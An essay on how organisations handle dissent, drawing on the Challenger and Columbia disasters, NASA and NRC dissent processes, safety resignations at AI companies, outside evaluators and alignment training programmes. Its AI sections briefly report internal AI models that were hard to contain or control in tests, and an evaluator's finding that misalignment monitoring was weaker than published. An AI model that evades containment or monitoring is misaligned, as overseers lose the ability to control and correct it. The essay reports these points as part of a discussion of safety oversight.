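The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but the night had been well below freezing, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, had feared that a booster joint would fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in writing six months before the Challenger launch that NASA could lose a shuttle because of the joint. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol told NASA by teleconference that it recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature of any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break. During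 the break, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president signed it.

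The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of O-ring problems. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

Thiokol had enough dissenters. They were experts who sincerely objected and told their managers, but those managers could settle the matter without telling anyone more senior that there had been a disagreement.

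The engineers could also have made a stronger case. The discussion covered only flights with O-ring damage, and since some of those had launched in warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, but the pattern was still a good reason to delay the launch.

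Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. That standard is far too high. If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, and the delay would remove the danger, then waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the shuttle exceeds 0.1%. A dissenter can therefore be right to object even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

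### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same events in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that they and the engineers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage through the procedures that should have guarded against it.

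Vaughan found that the same sequence recurred. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as a scorched ring, and formally recorded it as a risk. They studied the damage, explained it and concluded that the joint still had some margin. Managers then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When slightly worse damage appeared on a later flight, people compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

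The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, criticised one argument of this kind. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. But the rings were not designed to erode at all, so Feynman thought the damage showed that nobody properly understood the joint.

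A run of safe flights made the damage easier to accept. Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger's last launch followed 24 safe missions. If the engineers were right, a run that long had about a 79% chance of happening (0.99²⁴), so it was hardly any evidence against them.

The commission's findings suggest that NASA needed a better way to pass objections on to senior officials. If Vaughan is right that people at every level had already accepted the ring damage, NASA also needed somebody who had not. Her account is therefore better evidence for recruiting a contrarian. The Thiokol engineers had helped to justify earlier flights with damaged rings, which made it harder for them to explain why this flight was different. A newcomer who had never accepted the damage would not have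 had that difficulty, though their colleagues could have pointed to 24 apparent false alarms.

### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, but a similar problem was developing with the foam insulation on the shuttle's large fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) explains that early designers considered falling foam so dangerous that their specifications forbade it. Foam still came off during more than 80% of the 79 launches with usable pictures. As the shuttles kept returning, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, despite the written safety limit.

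On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* reproduces the accident investigation board's account of how engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning. They could not see how badly it had damaged the wing, so they tried to get pictures from military satellites or telescopes. The chair of the mission management team looked for someone with an official requirement for the pictures, did not find one, and ended the effort. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

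*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists eight "missed opportunities" during the flight. One was an unanswered email from the engineer Rodney Rocha, who asked four days into the mission whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. Rocha later drafted a much sharper message about the decision not to seek pictures, but did not send it to managers because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

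Like the Thiokol engineers, those studying the foam strike effectively had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They needed pictures to do so, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before requesting any. Some engineers told the board they had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Managers who said they had never heard the engineers' concerns did not convince the board, because those managers had done little to find out about them.

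NASA's safety staff were no substitute for these engineers. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the board found that the safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. Their job was to object, but they had too little independence or information to do it well, much as an assigned devil's advocate may have no real objections.

### Dissenters and routes

A warning prevents an accident only if several things happen in turn:

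chance of prevention = chance that someone notices × chance that they speak up × chance that the warning reaches a decision-maker × chance that the decision-maker acts

Suppose someone notices a particular fault 60% of the time and speaks up in 80% of those cases. If only 20% of these warnings reach a decision-maker, who acts on half of the warnings received, the organisation would prevent the accident 4.8% of the time.

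| Change | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Hire a contrarian, so that someone notices 90% of the time | 7.2% |
| Improve the route, so that 80% of warnings reach a decision-maker | 19.2% |
| Do both | 28.8% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether an organisation lacks dissenters or lacks a way for dissent to change decisions. In this example, improving the way dissent reaches decisions does far more good than hiring a contrarian. It also quadruples the gain from hiring one, from 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points.

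The order of priorities would be different in an organisation whose leaders listened to everyone but whose staff all shared a blind spot. The five-person safety team could tell which problem it has from its last few serious mistakes. It may need a contrarian if nobody foresaw them, but if somebody did, it should find out who heard the warning and what they did with it before hiring anyone.

### How NASA handles formal dissent now

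After the Columbia disaster, NASA strengthened its separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. The officials in these roles do not depend on a project's manager for their funding, so they can oppose the manager without risking their budgets.

NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes allow any team member to agree with a team decision, disagree but support it anyway, or disagree and file a formal dissent. Formal dissent is for decisions that the team member considers important enough to need review by higher-level management.

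The two sides then write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's reasoning and recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. If time is short, they can make their case in person and finish the paperwork afterwards. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's Administrator.

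Allowing dissenters to force a review would have stopped a manager from settling the dispute privately the night before Challenger's launch. It also avoids the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken member of a group can act for everyone, because dissenters cannot impose their own decision.

NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed a shuttle launch in 2006 because foam still posed a danger. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. O'Connor and Scolese did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely, which does not prove that Griffin was right, but this time he knew who disagreed and why when he made the decision.

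### The nuclear regulator's two channels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has separate channels for disagreement before and after a decision. According to an NRC poster, staff can use the non-concurrence process while a document is still a draft, and can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) once the agency has an established position. The NRC (2015) allowed both employees and contractors to use the DPO programme to challenge a staff view, an agency practice or a management decision.

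A DPO normally goes through these steps:

1. The person discusses the disagreement informally with management. If that does not settle it, they file a written statement of the agency's position, their own view and the likely consequences of leaving things as they are.
2. The DPO programme manager checks that the submission qualifies and forwards it to a senior manager, usually the head of the responsible office.
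3. The senior manager appoints a review panel. The person who filed the DPO can suggest candidates for one of the places.
4. The panel talks to that person, examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. The senior manager reads the report and makes a decision.
6. The person can appeal to a more senior official, usually the agency's Executive Director for Operations.

Documents released by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission show that an employee filed a differing professional opinion on 6 October 2008, challenging how the staff planned to close a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling water. The programme manager accepted it the same day and sent it ten days later to Eric Leeds, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. On 4 November, Leeds appointed three people to examine it (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*).

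The manager who receives a DPO may be responsible for the work it criticises, so the appeal is important. It came out of a long review of the programme, which the NRC's inspector general audited in 2000. According to the NRC, it set up a special panel the following year that included senior managers and a union representative. The panel's proposals included a new appeal process, a 120-day limit, recognition for people who filed, and steps to reduce their fear of retaliation (NRC, 2002).

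Even 120 days can be too long. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, criticises how the NRC handled a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it, but the owner asked for 21 days and later for 62. The NRC approved both requests, and its staff filed DPOs in protest. A panel that took the full 120 days would have reported after the 62 days were over. The NRC (2023) has since added a rapid resolution process and allowed more officials to decide cases, which may help. A safety team that advises on releases might have only a few weeks, so it would need a process more like the NRC's for draft documents, or the right to pause a release during a review.

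Staff rarely use either channel. The NRC received no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, although it had several thousand employees. DPOs seem to be rarer still. The one filed in October 2008 was numbered DPO-2008-001, which suggests it was the first that year.

Such low figures are hard to interpret. The agency would count 20 filings if 20 employees had serious objections and all filed, but also if 100 had serious objections and 80 were afraid to file. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore asks in *Fission Stories #194* how free NRC staff feel to use the channels. To measure retaliation, the agency would have to compare the later promotions and appraisals of people who filed with those of similar colleagues who did not. It would also need an anonymous survey to estimate how many people had kept quiet.

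The number of objections that succeed is no better a measure of quality. An agency that upheld no differing professional opinions (DPOs) might have excellent first decisions or a useless appeal process, and upholding every one would mean its first decisions were poor. Having experts judge a sample of closed cases without knowing the outcomes would be more informative.

The treatment of the Challenger engineers suggests that their colleagues had reason to fear speaking out. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility when he and Boisjoly testified. After members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left the industry.

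### Resignations from AI companies

In September and October 2026, two employees of leading AI companies publicly resigned over safety. Their cases show how people can take their dissent outside an organisation when they lose faith in its internal channels for raising concerns.

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September, he said on social media that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build extremely powerful AI because they trusted their rivals even less.

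Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the safety work could not withstand the pressure to move fast, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Nolan also reports that executives at both companies have been more reassuring, claiming that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

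Coxon was therefore not much of a contrarian at Anthropic on the size of the risk. The main disagreement was over whether to keep working there despite it. A hiring committee that asked only about a candidate's estimate of the risk could not have distinguished Coxon from Hubinger.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped write the company's framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) describes Robinson's October essay in The Atlantic, which criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. Robinson wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely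 manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), Robinson does not blame colleagues, but describes them as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, was similarly positive about the shuttle's workforce. If both were right, replacing a few individuals would not have solved either organisation's problem.

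People who resign publicly in dissent give something up, which is evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic. Some online commenters accused departing AI staff in general of speaking out only once they were rich. Giving up the stake makes that charge harder to apply to Coxon, but it does not show that his forecast is right.

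凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on Robinson's essay, also covers three people who had recently left OpenAI's safety and alignment work. OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company earlier, accepted that safety researchers cannot be free to reveal every technical secret, but thought outsiders needed to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting its secrets or punishing critics.

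California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is substantial and could lead to a catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what is being done about their concern. But a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not count as safety staff, and these provisions do not cover publishing an essay in a magazine.

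### Whether critics should leave

The economist Albert Hirschman described a general version of the problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or try to change it from inside. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they may also be the ones who would have complained most effectively.

Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers, 80 of whom think its next release should wait. Thirty of those 80 resign. The company replaces them, but only three of the recruits share their view, because most people who hold it no longer apply. The share who want to wait has fallen from 40% to about 27%, although nobody has changed their mind. This illustrates Sunstein's earlier point that departures make a group more uniform.

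In the letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and said he did not mean to judge those who stay. But he argued that their work was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

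Bengio also recalled that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. Someone who stays at a company to influence it may be reasoning the same way, and would find it hard to tell. Bengio has his own interest, though, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and the letter appeals for people to join such efforts.

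The two sides disagree mainly about whether an internal critic can still change a decision. If a researcher's objection would delay a dangerous release once in five years, leaving could do serious harm. But if managers would release the same models on the same dates whoever was on the safety team, the company loses very little protection when the critic leaves, and the critic may be able to tell the public what happened inside. Neither Bengio nor the people who stay have published a count of decisions that internal critics changed.

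Leaving can also put a critic in a better position. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move from Hubinger's team to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Benton argues that the public cannot demand restraint while it cannot see the most advanced work. At METR, Benton can still use knowledge gained inside a company, whereas Coxon planned to leave the industry altogether.

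The companies still have internal doubters after the resignations. In November, Mills reported for Axios that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had doubts about internal models that had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought they could fix this, others wanted to stop training, and staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

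A company in this position would gain more from a rule that sends employees' written objections to the people deciding on a release, and requires an answer before the launch, than from hiring one more worried employee. A contrarian might still help if they saw a flaw in the tests that all the worried employees had missed.

### Critics who work for someone else

Outside reviewers can disagree with a company without risking a promotion there. AI companies have long used outside evaluators, but in late 2026 two companies gave some of them much closer access.

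In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to resident examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

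Broad access helps an evaluator find problems that nobody has asked about and that an agreed scope could rule out. The evaluator's right to publish gives the company a reason to take objections seriously. A redaction can protect a trade secret without hiding the conclusion, but it can also remove the evidence readers need to judge it. A two-month delay might be harmless for a study of an old model but make a warning about the next one too late to be useful.

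METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows what such a critic can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

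METR's important disagreement was about why the risk is low, and a reader who checked only whether it agreed with the conclusion would have missed it. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the reassurance will not last as the models improve. METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for deep access, and shows what readers lose when they have to rely on the published version.

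An outside reviewer, like a second hiring committee, adds little if they share the first group's blind spots. Benton's move suggests that outside evaluators may know the companies well partly because they used to work there, but that background may also make them more likely to share the companies' blind spots.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can inform a company's managers and the public but cannot stop a release. An outside evaluator would therefore be a useful check on the five-person team's reports, but only a partial substitute for a contrarian colleague, who could question the tests while the team was still designing them.

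### Accidents that never happened

Investigations such as those into Challenger and Columbia provide very good evidence of how a warning got lost, but much weaker evidence of how often warnings are right, because commissions seldom investigate days when nothing went wrong.

The space shuttle flew 135 missions and broke up on two of them. Suppose engineers had seriously objected before 30 of those missions, including both that ended in disaster. Then 28 of the 30 objections would have preceded a safe return. Someone who read only the two accident reports would not learn this and might conclude that NASA should always have listened. A manager deciding whether to delay a launch would need to know about the safe returns as well as the disasters.

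A safe return does not prove that an objection was mistaken either. In December 1988, the crew of the shuttle Atlantis used a camera to inspect the underside of their craft and saw severe damage. Mission control, which had only poor-quality pictures, decided that the damage was nothing unusual. After Atlantis landed safely, workers found more than 700 damaged heat-shield tiles, including one that had come off. NASA reviewed the damage, but because the crew had survived, there was no public inquiry on the scale of the one that followed the loss of Columbia.

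Occasionally a comparison shows that an objection prevented a disaster. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The manufacturer kept pressing her for a decision. In countries where doctors prescribed the drug, thousands of babies were born with severely shortened limbs. Kelsey's objection worked because the company could not sell the drug in the United States without approval, and people recognised its value because they could see the harm in countries where the drug was sold.

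Most objections have no such comparison. If Kelsey had held back a safe and useful drug, patients would have suffered too, but probably nobody would have connected that with her decision. Outsiders' knowledge of AI companies has the same gap. An employee who resigns may reach millions of people, while one who persuades a manager to postpone a release may never be able to mention it. An employee who wrongly delays a safe model may never find out that it was safe.

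## What alignment programmes learned from recruiting unconventional thinkers

A few alignment programmes have deliberately recruited people who think differently from the rest of the field and published what happened. Their accounts are more relevant to a hiring committee than studies of shuttle accidents or famous scientists, because the recruits worked on alignment and the organisers had to choose them without knowing how they would turn out. But the programmes were small, and the organisers mostly judged the results themselves.

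### Refine's search for new agendas

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, ran a three-month programme called Refine from August to October 2022. Adam Shimi, who led it, thought none of the existing approaches to alignment looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he describes looking for resourceful people with "unorthodox shapes of minds" who would each create a radically different research agenda.

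Shimi thought mentoring was part of why the field had so few approaches. Most newcomers learned alignment from an established researcher and picked up that person's view of the problem along with the skills. Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi advised everyone as a generalist, looking for strengths and weaknesses in whatever they proposed.

The programme began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can learn about a problem like alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea and went through its assumptions and failings with Shimi. They then either developed the idea further or, if it no longer looked promising, wrote up what they had learned and started on another. Shimi hoped this would lead to more "productive mistakes", failed ideas that other people can build on.

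The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the alignment field well, two had thought a lot about the problem on their own, and one was fairly new to it. LessWrong's *Refine* page lists some of their posts, including one on testing safety proposals against different risk scenarios and another on treating AI safety like an engineering safety problem.

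A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi was still happy with much of what the programme did. Several alignment researchers told him the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, and became more productive. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

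Some of this evidence is weak. Participants could not know how useful the alternative would have been. Some alignment researchers also gave negative feedback. Shimi discounted it, arguing that the field is generally negative and that its praise therefore means more. That may be true, but by this reasoning it is hard to imagine what feedback would have counted against the programme.

Refine's score of 0 out of 5 also comes from too few people to distinguish a good programme from a useless one, though it makes a very high success rate unlikely. If each participant had a 20% chance of founding a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, all five would still fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With a 45% chance each, all five would fail about 5% of the time.

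### Why Refine missed its target

Shimi mostly blamed his own recruiting and teaching. Refine was meant to find people who would think differently from effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supply many alignment researchers, but he had advertised on websites and in chat groups that those communities used. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist.

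Shimi also thought he should have been stricter about who got in. In his view, such a programme needs people who want to start theoretical alignment work immediately, can cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas, and update after making mistakes. Most participants did well on these criteria, but all of them needed to improve on at least one. Although he had tried to recruit unorthodox thinkers, his criteria did not include holding unusual opinions.

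Shimi's other explanation is that Refine taught too little at the start. The idea behind the programme was to keep teaching light so that participants would not absorb the field's assumptions, but he came to think it should have included explicit exercises, a tour of current research and an early effort to find holes in existing ideas about alignment. The participants did learn the problem well in the end, but he thought that if they had learned it sooner, he would have spent much less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to it.

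This is a warning against relying on ignorance of a field to keep a newcomer's thinking fresh. Someone who doesn't know why researchers make an assumption is poorly equipped to say what is wrong with it. The penalty for changing fields is consistent with this. But Shimi's explanations remain untested because he decided not to run a second cohort.

By then Shimi also doubted the goal of creating new researchers. He argued that it postpones the hard question of what needs doing to solve alignment and leaves it to the next generation. That can be sensible if the field has decades, but it is less attractive if powerful AI will arrive soon. He also stopped because he led a team at Conjecture that worked on the hard question directly, and he thought his time was better spent there.

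Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi later replied that judging it only by the new directions it produced was a bit harsh. They argued that even a programme that did everything right should expect very few, and that the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another person suggested asking established researchers whether each participant was well on the way to a promising new direction. Both agreed that three months was too short.

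The participants' later careers support the point about time. In 2023, Leake founded Orthogonal, which aimed to write down in formal mathematics a goal that would be safe to give to an extremely capable AI. Most alignment researchers were doing very different work. That year, Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Linsefors was a mentor at a 2026 alignment seminar. At least three of the five therefore stayed in the field, and two helped start organisations with distinctive agendas within about a year of the 0 out of 5 result.

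Refine may not be the reason its participants founded organisations. People who spend three months on a programme for independent thinkers are already unusually determined, and some of the five were working on alignment before it began. Without a comparison group of similar applicants who didn't attend, nobody can say how many would have founded an organisation anyway. Founding an organisation also doesn't prove that the idea behind it is good.

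### What safety teams wanted to hire in 2024

Shimi was content to let other programmes, especially MATS, train new researchers. MATS pairs each trainee with an experienced mentor. It began with a pilot for five people, including Ryan Kidd, a physicist who now helps run the programme.

The MATS research phase lasts only ten weeks, while the skills usually take years to learn, so the organisers mostly look for applicants who are nearly ready. They need to know what employers want, and in the winter and spring of 2024 they interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. Reporting the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) sorted researchers into three rough types:

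- Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and sometimes create new frameworks. Examples are Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each result and choose the next experiment well. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda are examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

| Kind of work | Most wanted | Next |
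|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI developers | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted a connector, although most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative new agendas.

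Employers had practical reasons for preferring iterators to connectors. The large developers' safety teams had a long list of experiments to run. Most small organisations began with one connector pursuing one vision, and hiring a second person with a different vision would mean paying someone who would dispute the founder's. An inexperienced iterator can also be useful almost at once, whereas a connector may need years of reading and debate before producing anything.

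Connectors are also hard to recognise. A few interviewees trusted intelligence measures or programming tests, but the method with the most support was a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Some growing organisations thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they hired for cooperation and relied on existing leaders for vision. Their view is an impression reported in interviews, and nobody measured either trait.

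These results are weak evidence against hiring contrarians, because a connector need not be a contrarian. A connector can build a framework on assumptions that everybody accepts, and an iterator can run a quick experiment because they think the field's favourite assumption is false. The interviews also measured demand, which is a poor guide to value here because a founder who already has an agenda gains little from a rival one, while the field as a whole may gain a lot.

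The hypothetical five-person safety team is most like the teams in the table's first row. Its conventional candidate resembles an iterator. A contrarian who can turn an objection to current methods into an experiment within a month would suit this team much better than one who needs three years to develop a theory.

### Employers in late 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. The preference for iterators remained. The main obstacle to growth was now a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers, even at organisations with the money to hire them.

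Teichman calls the result "hyper-selectivity". A team whose senior researchers have no time to train anyone can take only people who can work almost alone from the start, and it cannot risk a bad hire. Employers therefore relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

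This way of hiring is sensible for each employer but probably hard on contrarians. Someone new to the field has no trusted colleague to recommend them, and someone who has spent two years telling well-known researchers that they are wrong may struggle to get a warm reference from one. This can happen even if the organisations don't dislike unusual views. A hiring committee could partly correct for it by asking referees how good a candidate's arguments are, separately from whether the referees agree with them.

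Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, because a three-month fellowship often failed to show whether someone was independent or only worked well under close supervision. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Longer observation seems better for assessing a contrarian with a new agenda, while a short trial seems better for checking whether a candidate can challenge a result without starting a feud.

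AI was also changing which skills employers valued. Experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out experiments and more people with good judgement about which experiments to run. Most of the technical organisations in the study expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

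If AI can test ten frameworks in the time a team once needed for one, a person who can think of the other nine becomes more valuable. But a recruit who produces frameworks faster than anyone can evaluate them would still be a burden, and faster experiments also make it easier for a conventional team to test an idea it doesn't believe in. AI may also learn to propose good frameworks. Most forecasters have underestimated its progress, so a team should be careful about hiring someone on the assumption that humans will keep this advantage for long.

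The employers' forecast has no track record either. Replying to a reader's question, one respondent said that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The respondent's impression was that the three types still made sense, while large developers increasingly wanted a mixture of connector and iterator.

Kidd, by contrast, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that the field's most neglected opportunity was finding amplifiers. He also said that MATS had chosen its mentors through a committee of the same experts whom its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, would consult about grants. Haimes was wary of this, and Kidd replied that the funder now trusts MATS to make its own decisions. Even so, trainees learn agendas that a committee of established experts already thinks are promising, which is more or less the opposite of what Refine wanted.

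### Researchers from other disciplines

Principles of Intelligence, formerly Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), recruits people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, such as neuroscientists. It pairs most of them with alignment mentors for three months.

It mainly selects for an unusual background, like the marine biologist's, so the fellowship is better evidence about idea diversity than about contrarians.

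The first cohort of the PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience, three from biology, and the rest from economics, chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress and that the fellowship significantly changed what 12 of them did. Six of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was a better use of their time than the alternative.

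The organisers reported that fellows published less than they had hoped, partly because academics preferred to wait for a finished paper rather than post early ideas where others could criticise them. They also reported that people with little research experience struggled, and that PIBBSS attracted few political theorists, legal scholars or sociologists despite deliberately looking outside the usual fields. This suggests that Shimi's remedy of wider advertising is difficult to carry out.

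In 2023, PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows, who had about three more years of research experience on average. It also asked them for three progress reports and a public talk, and the organisers were considerably happier with the research. One fellow, the law professor Gabriel Weil, published an idea that a team of computer scientists might never have had, which was to make AI developers liable for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure.

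The 2024 cohort was smaller, with 12 projects, and did more work on present-day AI models. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS reports that one mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in the study of how AI models work internally. That is respectable for a newcomer, but about three papers in ten are better. Most of the published outcomes are competent research and successful career changes, and few are candidates for a breakthrough.

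The strongest candidate came from people whom PIBBSS supported outside the summer fellowship. Adam Shai and colleagues used ideas from a branch of physics and mathematics to show that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can hold a geometric map of its uncertainty about the process that produces its data. The work gave researchers a new way to study models. PIBBSS (2024) reported that it was also the year's most upvoted research post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though upvotes measure popularity.

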